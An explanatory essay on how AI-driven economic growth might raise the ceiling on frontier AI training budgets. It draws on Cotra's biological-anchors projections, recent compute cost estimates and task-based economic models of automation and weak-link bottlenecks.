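# AI-driven economic growth and the ceiling on AI training budgets

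## The cap on training budgets as a share of the economy

Modern AI systems are neural networks that learn through training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit the data. So far, larger computations have fairly regularly produced more capable systems. Many forecasters therefore predict when AI will reach some level of ability by asking how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. A current example is the AI Futures Model, which its makers describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It originally used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to set the amount of computation needed to train a fully automated programmer.

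The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. What a developer can afford depends on three things:

effective compute in the largest run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

FLOP per dollar describes the hardware, and multiplying it by the dollars spent gives the number of operations the training run performs. Algorithmic efficiency accounts for better methods. If researchers find a way to reach the same result with half the operations, efficiency and effective compute both double. Because the numbers are very large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. On this scale, gains in budget, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency add together. Ten times the budget and ten times the FLOP per dollar add two OOMs, and doubling either adds about 0.3.

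The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives recent growth rates for these factors. Each year developers could put about 3.6 times as much physical compute into the largest run and use it about 3.0 times as efficiently, for a combined factor of 10.7, or slightly more than one order of magnitude. Part of the 3.6 comes from longer training runs, which fall under dollars in the identity above because a longer run occupies the chips for more time.

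### Why spending needs a limit

Of the three factors, spending can rise fastest in the short run, because a company can decide to spend ten times more without discovering anything. It also reaches its limit soonest. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. *AI and Compute*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected that trend forward. Had the pace continued at constant prices, the cost of a single leading model would have overtaken the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States, the value of everything the country produces in a year, in June 2026. Cheaper chips would delay this only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two.

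A forecast that ties capability to compute therefore needs a point at which spending stops growing faster than the economy. That point is the *ceiling*, the maximum spending on one training run that a model of AI progress allows, set as a share of a country's GDP or of gross world product (GWP), which is GDP for the whole world. The *spending share* is the fraction of output that actually goes to the largest run. It can stay far below the ceiling for decades, and it is far below the ceiling in 2026.

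Forecasters have good reason to state the cap as a share of the economy rather than a dollar amount. Training runs use chips, electricity, buildings and skilled workers that others also want, and the share measures what fraction of the economy's resources is unavailable for other uses. Shares also let forecasters compare training budgets with major projects of the past, when the economy was smaller and a dollar bought more.

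### Cotra's projection

The best-known ceiling comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute a transformative model would need from several comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, or that of all animal nervous systems over evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises the central estimates as ranging from about 10^28 FLOP for the brain's lifetime to about 10^41 for evolution. Cotra then projected the three factors of effective compute to find when each requirement would become affordable. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

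*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, quotes her reasoning for the spending part of that projection. She started from a training run costing $1 billion in 2025. Reaching that figure required spending to double about every six months from 2020, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google.

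Cotra next estimated what a company might spend on a training run by 2040 if it saw a chance to build a transformative model. The largest technology companies held between $50 billion and somewhat over $100 billion in cash, and their market values were around ten times as large, close to $1 trillion. She supposed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for the project, which would raise hundreds of billions of dollars. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for the final run, leaving about $100 billion for the run itself. Spending would have to double roughly every two years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years. Her best-guess forecast used a slightly longer doubling time of 2.5 years, which she later confirmed to Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar as her figure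 from 2025 onwards.

Spending growth slows as it nears the ceiling, which Cotra put at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, the budget grows only as fast as that economy, at an assumed 3% a year (close to the US average of recent decades), and so doubles every 23 years. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she said that the projection reaches the ceiling around 2050, at something like $800 billion, and later passes $1 trillion. The rise in spending up to the ceiling increases effective compute by a little under three orders of magnitude.

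The 1% cap rests on two precedents and is already fairly generous compared with them. By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, or 0.34% a year. The Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon, cost about 3.6% over its four peak years, or 0.9% a year. Lawfare puts both at about 0.4% a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, which would make 1% well over twice the annual spending on either. Cotra's ceiling also covers only the compute for one training run, and by her ratio the whole project would cost 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The low end of that range falls between the total costs of the two precedents, and the high end is far above both. Governments paid for the bomb and the Moon landings out of taxes and expected no profit, whereas Cotra's path up to 2040 depends on what a company can raise.

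Cotra set the cap as a share of one country's GDP. A reader of the draft questioned this because the companies concerned sell to the whole world, and estimated that a global base might raise the ceiling about fourfold. Cotra replied that she had considered gross world product, but then wanted to lower the percentage because coordination across the world would probably be weaker than within something the size of a nation. She kept GDP because it offered more points of reference, and said she felt quite uncertain about the choice. If a wider base comes with a lower percentage, the ceiling in dollars changes less than it would from the change of base alone.

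Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* treats $233 billion, about 1% of American GDP in 2021, as an important threshold for the cost of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a government project with the same share of GDP as the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at their peaks could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a 2023 simulation developed from Cotra's framework, allows higher caps.

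### How much depends on the spending path

Cotra told Filan that some critics thought her ceiling was too high because a trillion-dollar training run seemed absurd, while others thought it was too low because a transformative model would be worth much more. She also said that if spending doubles every year, it reaches 1% of GDP around 2035, and the probability of transformative AI by 2036 rises from 20% to 25%. If spending doubles every three years, it doesn't reach that level until 2070. Raising the ceiling to 10% of GDP mostly affects the middle and later decades, because spending doesn't come near even the 1% ceiling before then.

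In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Their median forecasts implied that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years, from a base of $35 million in 2024. By 2023 a training run had already cost more than that. When the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar replaced Cotra's figures for spending, hardware prices and algorithms with the superforecasters' figures, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The doubling time of spending accounted for more of the gap than any other input they could compare.

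*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra's forecasts of both spending and FLOP per dollar were close, and attributes most of the error in her dates to algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year when she had expected about 30%. The accuracy of her spending forecast so far is good evidence for the early part of her curve, but almost no evidence about the ceiling, because no training run has approached it yet.

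### What a fixed growth rate leaves out

A *fixed-growth ceiling* rises 3% a year regardless of how AI affects the economy. It is odd to use one in a forecast of transformative AI, because Cotra's working definition of transformative AI is AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five.

The oddity is smaller than it looks, because Cotra's model estimates the first year in which somebody can afford to train a transformative AI system, and any growth that system causes comes too late to help pay for it. Only growth from earlier, weaker systems could raise the ceiling in time. The ceiling itself gives a reason to think such systems could change the growth rate, since nobody spends 1% of a large country's output on a single computation without strong grounds for expecting a return. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance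 of computing power, told Fortune (2024) that for a budget of that size "the capabilities need to be quite good". Cotra made her spending estimates on a similar condition, telling Filan that they assume people believe they have a good shot at an extraordinary system. One improvement she suggested was to model the revenue that AI brings in and investors can reinvest. If that revenue reached hundreds of billions of dollars, a great many firms would already be using AI in production.

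Elsewhere in the report, Cotra says that weaker systems could matter economically. She thought it likely that neural networks trained with methods much like those of 2020 could automate, or make far more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people did at the time. Her examples include customer service, routine coding and personal assistance. In a footnote, she warns that automating a given percentage of work would shrink the workforce by much less, because new technology creates new jobs. She also expected AI companies to grow "significantly as a share of the economy" over twenty years if progress continued, and to borrow more as a result. In her projection, AI therefore increases the money available for training by giving AI companies a larger share of an economy that still grows at 3%. She does not include any effect of AI on the economy's total size.

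Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar report that at least one participant in the 2022 tournament forecast astronomical spending on the largest future experiment, on the grounds that AI might drive an economic explosion.

The omission may not matter much. In Cotra's central case, spending reaches the ceiling only around 2050, when her model already gives nearly even odds that a transformative model is affordable, so a faster-rising ceiling would mainly affect the later half of her distribution. Investors can also act on expected returns. A company might persuade lenders with impressive research results years before AI shows up in national accounts, and its budget could then reach 1% of GDP while growth was still ordinary. The growth from weaker systems may also be small. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out modest, substantial and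 extreme paths for AI between 2026 and 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. If that path is right, 3% will remain a tolerable approximation for some years.

### The output loop and the research loop

Once AI can change the growth rate, the budget both affects AI progress and depends on it. This feedback is the *output loop*, and it has four links:

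1. Capability to output. More capable AI raises total production, to the extent that firms put it to work and the tasks left to people do not hold everything else back.
2. Output to budget. A larger economy lifts the ceiling in proportion. At an unchanged spending share, it lifts actual spending in proportion too.
3. Budget to compute. Developers have to turn the money into chips, data centres and electricity, all of which take time to build.
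4. Compute to capability. A larger training run yields a more capable model, which can raise output again.

AI can also improve itself more directly through the *research loop*, in which it speeds up the search for better algorithms or the design of better chips. This raises algorithmic efficiency or FLOP per dollar without increasing total output. Davidson's summary of his model, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, replaces Cotra's steady trends in both quantities with progress that depends on research spending, which accelerates as human-level AI approaches. Both loops increase effective compute, so a forecast that includes both can give an early date even if economic growth contributes very little.

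## How much economic growth adds to a training budget

The ceiling is the product of two numbers:

ceiling = maximum share × output

The ceiling on a training budget is economic output multiplied by the share of output that can be spent on training, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. This is exact for logarithmic rates and nearly right for small percentages. For example, if output grows 10% in a year and the permitted share rises 5%, from 1% to 1.05%, the ceiling rises 15.5%, slightly more than the 15% sum. If the share is constant, as in Cotra's projection, the ceiling grows as fast as the economy.

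Over ten years, ordinary growth of 3% a year (after inflation) multiplies the ceiling by 1.3, or 0.13 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Growth of 10% multiplies it by 2.6 (0.41 OOMs). Growth of 30%, roughly what Davidson and Epoch AI call explosive, multiplies it by 13.8 (1.14 OOMs). A decade of explosive growth therefore allows a training run about ten times as expensive as a decade of ordinary growth does.

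A modeller can get the same tenfold increase at once by setting the share at 10% of output instead of 1%. Tripling the share raises the budget as much as about four years of growth at 30%, or thirty-seven years at 3%. Nobody knows the right share to within a factor of three, so uncertainty about it can easily outweigh several years of very fast growth.

### What growth saves in waiting time

Suppose a system needs ten times (one OOM) more effective compute than the ceiling now allows, and a developer is already spending up to the ceiling. The developer has to wait for better hardware, better algorithms and a larger economy to close the gap together:

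wait in years = gap in OOMs ÷ (OOMs per year from FLOP per dollar + algorithmic efficiency + output)

If FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years, or grow about 32% a year, each adds 0.12 OOMs of effective compute a year, for a total of 0.24. An economy growing at 3% adds another 0.013, so the wait for a system that needs one more OOM is 1 ÷ 0.254, or 3.9 years. At 10% growth the wait is 3.5 years. With explosive growth of 30%, the economy adds 0.114 and the wait is 2.8 years, a little over a year shorter than at 3%.

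Both technical inputs have improved faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The figure divides the peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until the middle of 2024, and then a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

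Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 2.5-fold and 3-fold growth a year for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. For training as a whole, it lists 3.5-fold and 10-fold. The 10-fold figure is the best guess of a researcher at Epoch AI, who gives an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold and says his guess might vary from day to day.

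With FLOP per dollar growing at 49% a year, the wait for one OOM is as follows.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Wait with 3% economic growth | Wait with 30% economic growth | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 24.6 months | 20.4 months | 4.2 months |
| 2.5-fold | 20.5 months | 17.5 months | 3.0 months |
| 3-fold | 18.1 months | 15.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 3.5-fold | 16.4 months | 14.4 months | 2.0 months |
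| 10-fold | 10.1 months | 9.3 months | 0.8 months |

The saving is now a few months instead of the year in the first example, and less than a month on the fastest estimate. The economy still contributes 0.114 OOMs a year, but hardware and algorithms now contribute 0.65 (at 3-fold efficiency growth), up from 0.24. Uncertainty about chips has little effect on the saving, which at 3-fold efficiency growth ranges only from 2.1 to 2.7 months across Epoch AI's interval.

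The table uses the generous assumption that the economy jumps to 30% growth on the first day. If the jump comes a year later, most of the wait is already over, and the saving in the 3-fold case drops from 2.4 months to 0.8. But the saving is proportional to the gap, so a system that needs five more OOMs would arrive after six and a half years instead of seven and a half, provided the economy kept growing at 30% throughout.

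The table may also understate the value of growth. Researchers measured these efficiency gains while training runs were getting much larger every year, and some improvements help more at larger scale. In experiments cited by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some of the gains that appear to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from applying a few old ones to larger runs.

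Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, but a developer at a ceiling that rises 3% a year could expand its runs only about 1.5-fold a year, almost entirely thanks to cheaper computation. This slower growth would also slow efficiency gains that depend on scale. If efficiency fell back to doubling every 2.5 years while chips kept improving at 49% a year, explosive growth would save nearly ten months per order of magnitude. The experiments behind this argument used very small runs, at most 10^18 FLOP, so it is hard to say how much efficiency gains would slow.

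### What the largest run costs in 2026

These savings apply only to a developer that already spends as much as the ceiling allows, because a higher ceiling has no effect on one that spends less.

Economic growth could still raise such a developer's budget if the spending share did not depend on output, but the effect is tiny at current rates. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has been growing 3.5-fold a year. Combined with better chips and 3-fold annual efficiency growth, this increases effective compute tenfold every ten months. Explosive economic growth would shorten those ten months by a little over three weeks.

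How far spending is below the ceiling depends on the cost of the largest training run, which developers rarely disclose. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run in the series cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates cover hardware wear and energy use, and exist for only some models.

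A second estimate starts from the number of operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a figure is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Denain and Wu use a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, utilisation of 15% to 35% and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The middle of both ranges gives 560 million chip-hours and a cost of about $1.3 billion, and the extremes give $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. The middle estimate is probably high, because rental prices include the owner's profit and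 Denain and Wu chose low utilisation to study Chinese companies whose chips have slower memory and connections. It is still close to the $1 billion that Cotra tentatively projected for 2025.

Undisclosed runs in 2026 may well have cost more, but company budgets limit how much more. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That sum has to cover serving customers as well as research. Denain and Wu found that only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Even if the whole $50 billion went to research, at the same ratio the year's final runs would cost about $5 billion in total. A range of $1 billion to $5 billion for the largest single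 run in 2026 therefore seems reasonable.

### One run compared with all AI investment

One per cent of American GDP in 2025 was roughly $305 billion, based on the GDP of about $30.5 trillion implied by Epoch AI's conversion of the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP into current dollars. One per cent of gross world product is somewhat over $1 trillion, and the calculations below use $1.1 trillion.

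| Spending in 2026 | Amount | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, low estimate | $1 billion | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| Largest training run, high estimate | $5 billion | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| All of OpenAI's compute | $50 billion | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| All AI capital spending, annual rate | nearly $1 trillion | about 3% | almost 1% |

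The ceiling does not limit training budgets in 2026. The largest run would have to cost about 60 to 300 times as much to reach the ceiling, 1% of American GDP. The cost of a run is uncertain, but even if OpenAI spent its entire compute budget for the year on one model, it would spend only a sixth of that amount.

Total investment is much larger than the budget for a single training run. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) adds up the published plans of the four companies in the table. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, though some of that money has nothing to do with AI. The figure for all AI capital spending comes from Epoch AI (May 2026). Cotra's 1% applies to the compute for one run, so that figure does not show that the world has already passed the ceiling.

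The two quantities differ by a factor of several hundred because most of the world's AI chips are used for other work. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operating total at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. Each developer splits its chips between serving customers and research, and the research chips are split between experiments and final training runs.

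### When spending would reach the ceiling

If the largest training run costs $5 billion at the end of 2026 and that cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it will reach a ceiling of 1% of American GDP after 3.4 years, in spring 2030, assuming the ceiling rises by 3% a year. If the ceiling rises by 30% a year, this takes 4.2 years, until early 2031. With a ceiling of 1% of gross world product, it takes 4.4 years at 3% growth and 5.4 years at 30%. Starting from $1 billion instead adds about 1.3 years in the 3% cases and 1.6 years in the 30% cases. All of these dates are well before 2050, when Cotra expected spending to reach her ceiling.

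The training runs in the two economies would be identical until the spring of 2030, when the developer in the slower economy would have to start spending less than the one in the fast economy. By early 2031, after four years of explosive growth that began immediately, the ceiling in the fast economy would be $900 billion, about 2.6 times the $345 billion ceiling in the slower one. With chips improving by 49% a year and algorithms 3-fold a year, the developer in the slower economy could match the effective compute of the $900 billion run less than eight months later.

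Spending probably could not follow this path, however. A training run at the fixed-growth ceiling in 2030 would cost nearly $340 billion. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied (OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers), final training runs made up 10% to 23% of research compute spending. At those ratios, a single developer would spend $1.5 trillion to $3.5 trillion a year on research compute, well above what the whole world now invests in AI.

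According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute about 4-fold a year while the world's total has grown about 3-fold, so their share has risen. If they started with 20% of the total and this continued, they would hold around 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Keeping up 4-fold growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

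If that is right, faster growth would first matter by raising the total that companies can invest in AI, while the largest training run still cost far less than 1% of GDP. Company finances already show some signs of strain. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But they can still borrow, and a case study of Anthropic listed there concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

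Suppose that spending on the largest run slows to 70% growth a year, the recent growth rate of capital spending at the big cloud companies. Starting from $5 billion, it would reach 1% of American GDP in early 2035 if GDP grows 3% a year, and in 2042 if GDP grows 30% a year. Until then, the budget would depend on what AI companies could earn and raise. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" in the loop can also mean the revenue of a single AI firm, which buys more chips as its models improve. They add that this is already happening without any large effect on GDP. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion.

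## From AI capability to higher output, and the limit set by human labour

Explosive growth would raise the ceiling on training budgets considerably, but AI would first have to produce that growth. Economists usually study this with a *task-based model*, which treats output as the combined result of many tasks, such as welding a car door, checking an invoice or lifting a patient out of bed. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Output rises when AI takes over more tasks, but how much it rises depends heavily on the tasks that people still have to do.

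### The gain from automating a share of the tasks

In a hypothetical economy without equipment, people do all the work and divide their time evenly among the tasks. AI then takes over a share x of the tasks, weighted by economic value. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy splits the resulting gain in output into two parts.

The first comes from the workers who used to do the automated tasks and now move to the others. The same number of people cover only a fraction 1 − x of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour. As long as AI raises the output of its own tasks by the same factor, the whole economy grows by that factor:

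minimum gain = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

If AI does half the tasks, output doubles.

The second part arises because AI can do far more of its tasks than people ever did, since a company can run a great many copies. The value of this extra work depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The usual formula is

output = [average over all tasks of (amount of the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

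where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). A negative ρ means an elasticity below one. In that case output is higher when the average in the brackets is smaller, and the best AI can do is to shrink its own tasks' contribution to zero by performing them in unlimited quantity. The brackets then contain only the human tasks, which make up 1 − x of the total, each at 1/(1 − x) times its original amount. With original output counted as 1, this gives

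maximum gain = [(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which gives an elasticity of two-thirds, an exponent of 3 and a maximum gain of 1/(1 − x)^3. He calls the evidence for this guess only weakly relevant. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.3, which lowers the exponent to about 1.4.

| Share of tasks AI performs | Minimum gain | Maximum gain, elasticity 0.3 | Maximum gain, elasticity two-thirds |
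|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 7.2 times | 64 times |

Part of the range comes from uncertainty about how much AI labour companies will run. With half the tasks automated and Davidson's elasticity, output rises by a factor of 4.6 if AI does ten times as much of each of its tasks as people do of each of theirs. If AI does a hundred times as much, output rises by a factor of 6.6, not far from the limit of 8. The rest of the range comes from uncertainty about the elasticity. This part grows quickly with the automated share, x, because the elasticity sets the exponent on 1/(1 − x).

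When the elasticity is zero, tasks combine like left and right shoes, where the number of usable pairs equals the smaller of the two counts. If AI takes over left shoes and every shoemaker switches to right ones, the economy gets twice as many pairs. Any further left shoes add nothing, so the maximum gain equals the minimum. At an elasticity of one or more, the gain has no maximum, because unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited.

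An elasticity below one also shifts spending away from the tasks that AI makes cheaper. When a task becomes much cheaper, buyers want more of it, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so total spending on it falls. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. In the example with a hundred times as much AI work per task, the automated half of the economy shrinks from 50% of spending to about 9%, even though total output is 6.6 times as large. This is awkward for a developer that pays for training out of its own revenue, because the economy can grow a great deal while the share of it spent on AI's work falls.

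### The limit set by equipment

Real production also needs buildings, vehicles and machine tools, which neither people nor AI can replace. In the fuller version of Davidson's model, this physical capital performs a fixed fraction of tasks. His "wild guess" in the Open Philanthropy report is that world output would rise about sixfold if AI could do every cognitive task and unlimited copies were available, but there were no additional equipment.

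Sixfold growth would raise the ceiling by nearly 0.8 OOMs, but the sixfold figure is again sensitive to the elasticity between labour's tasks and capital's. If labour earns half of world income, as Davidson approximates, the formula gives a factor of six at an elasticity of about 0.72 and only 1.35 at 0.3. As the economy gets richer, it can build more equipment, so this limit loosens with time.

Including capital also lowers the gain from partial automation. Davidson estimates that AI able to take over 20% of cognitive tasks would add roughly $10 trillion a year to a $100 trillion world economy, because half of output goes to labour and those tasks account for a fifth of that half. This 10% gain compares with at least 25% in the economy without equipment.

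### Weak links in the historical record

Charles Jones has made the best-known case that human labour will keep growth slow for a long time. He calls tasks that hold back total output *weak links*. In 1986, for example, the failure of a rubber seal, the O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although nearly everything else on board worked. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to computing. A pocket device now has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) raises the question of whether anyone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become would have predicted such ordinary growth.

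The comparison is good evidence that vast improvement at some tasks can leave total output almost unchanged. It is weaker evidence about AI, because computers improved enormously at a fairly narrow set of tasks, whereas people hope AI will keep taking on new ones.

Jones helped develop an earlier version of the task model in which machines and workers never got better at a given task and the automated share followed a preset path. Bottlenecks could restrain growth in that model, but growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In their 2026 paper, Jones and Tonetti let machines and people improve at different rates on each task and try to measure those rates. They use official data on the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023 and shorter series for industries such as computers and retail.

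Official statistics don't record how many tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how far each task was automated at different dates. By these estimates, machines did about a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

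In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine costs the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving at a task where a person would have improved very little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Their reasoning also shows that Davidson's 1/(1 − x) isn't strictly a minimum, because it leaves out the cost of running AI. If the AI that takes over a task uses resources worth as much as the worker it replaces, output hardly changes at first.

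Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that additional workers and equipment do not explain) would not have occurred. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure is 57%.

These numbers are far from settled. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises a talk the two economists gave in February, when they attributed around half of past growth to automation. The March paper is still marked preliminary. It also depends on ChatGPT's estimates more than the headline result suggests. If the true rate of automation was half as fast, the advantage of machines over people could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year.

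Even taken at face value, the history supports both sides. Machines took over most of the tasks on the list without growth accelerating, which fits Jones's warning. But automation also appears to have produced most of the growth, and if so, much faster automation should produce much faster growth.

### Unlimited software and unlimited thinking

To show how strongly weak links bind, Jones and Tonetti calculate the effect of making some tasks infinitely productive while everything else stays the same:

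gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here, s is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks, and σ is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Infinite software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity were 0.5, and by less than 1% if it were 0.3.

They then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. They count this work as half of labour's income, or a third of GDP, and find that GDP would rise by only about 18%.

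The gain from unlimited thinking is this small partly because the calculation holds everything else constant, which leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to physical work and did it as well as the people already there, the amount of labour in physical tasks would double. The same production function, with equipment unchanged, would then give much larger gains.

| GDP after AI takes over all cognitive work | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity two-thirds |
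|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers stay idle | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Displaced workers move to physical tasks | 1.5 times | 3.1 times |

In the more generous row, the ceiling on training budgets is 0.2 to 0.5 OOMs higher. That is a modest effect for so extreme an assumption, but it could be larger, because the calculation does not include firms' extra investment in equipment or the faster research, including research on robots, that unlimited cognitive labour would bring.

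### Simulations of the next decades

Jones and Tonetti add research in a second model, in which part of each year's output pays for new ideas. The ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks, and output rises, which pays for more ideas. They call this a flywheel, and run the model under two sets of assumptions about how quickly machines improve.

In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. That would raise the ceiling by 0.05 OOMs, so a ceiling that assumes constant growth would be an excellent approximation for any forecast that ends before 2060. The paths with full and incomplete automation remain indistinguishable for 75 years, so whether machines will eventually do everything hardly matters over this period.

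In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (The equations break down at that point, and no real economy would reach it.) In May 2026, Jones presented a newer run called "Moore's Law Everywhere", with growth of 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. By 2040, income per person is about 3.2 times its old trend, enough to raise the ceiling on training budgets by half an order of magnitude.

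The dates in the faster scenario may be too early, because the simulated economy starts in 2020 and already grows at more than 4% a year, twice the historical average. An economy that began to speed up only now would reach each milestone later, unless AI made machines improve even faster than computers have. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts such an acceleration, and growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones allows for.

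Jones and Tonetti summarise the difference between their scenarios in one number, which measures how strongly the flywheel reinforces itself. Growth explodes if the number is above 1. It is 2.06 in the computer scenario and 0.95 in the historical one. At 0.95, growth would still eventually approach 19% a year, but this would take far more than a century. They regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect something in between, which could fall on either side of the threshold for an explosion.

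### How fast automation has to spread

The reply to the weak-link argument is that a bottleneck lasts only as long as people keep doing the task. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study a model in which growth explodes if the combined feedback from technology and higher output outweighs diminishing returns to research. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

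How fast that is for output as a whole follows from equations that Jones and Tonetti themselves use. When capital's share of income is steady and other sources of productivity growth are negligible,

growth in output per person = improvement of people at each task + automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)

The automation rate is the fraction of the *remaining* human tasks that machines take over each year. At the historical rate of 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.3, automation contributes about 2.4% a year.

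Explosive growth of 30% a year would require much faster automation. If people don't improve at all, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year at an elasticity of 0.3, or about 8% at Davidson's value of two-thirds. The share of tasks left to people would then halve every 3.8 or 7.9 years, respectively, compared with roughly every 41 years at the historical rate.

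If the human share halves at regular intervals, growth is fast but steady. The growth rate keeps rising, which growth theorists call an explosion, only if each halving takes less time than the one before. If automation meets that condition, a low elasticity delays and weakens the acceleration but does not prevent it.

The same arithmetic implies that most of the gain comes late. Moving from 90% to 95% automation halves the human share, so it raises output by the same factor as automating the first 50%. Slow early growth is therefore equally compatible with very fast growth later and with automation stalling before then.

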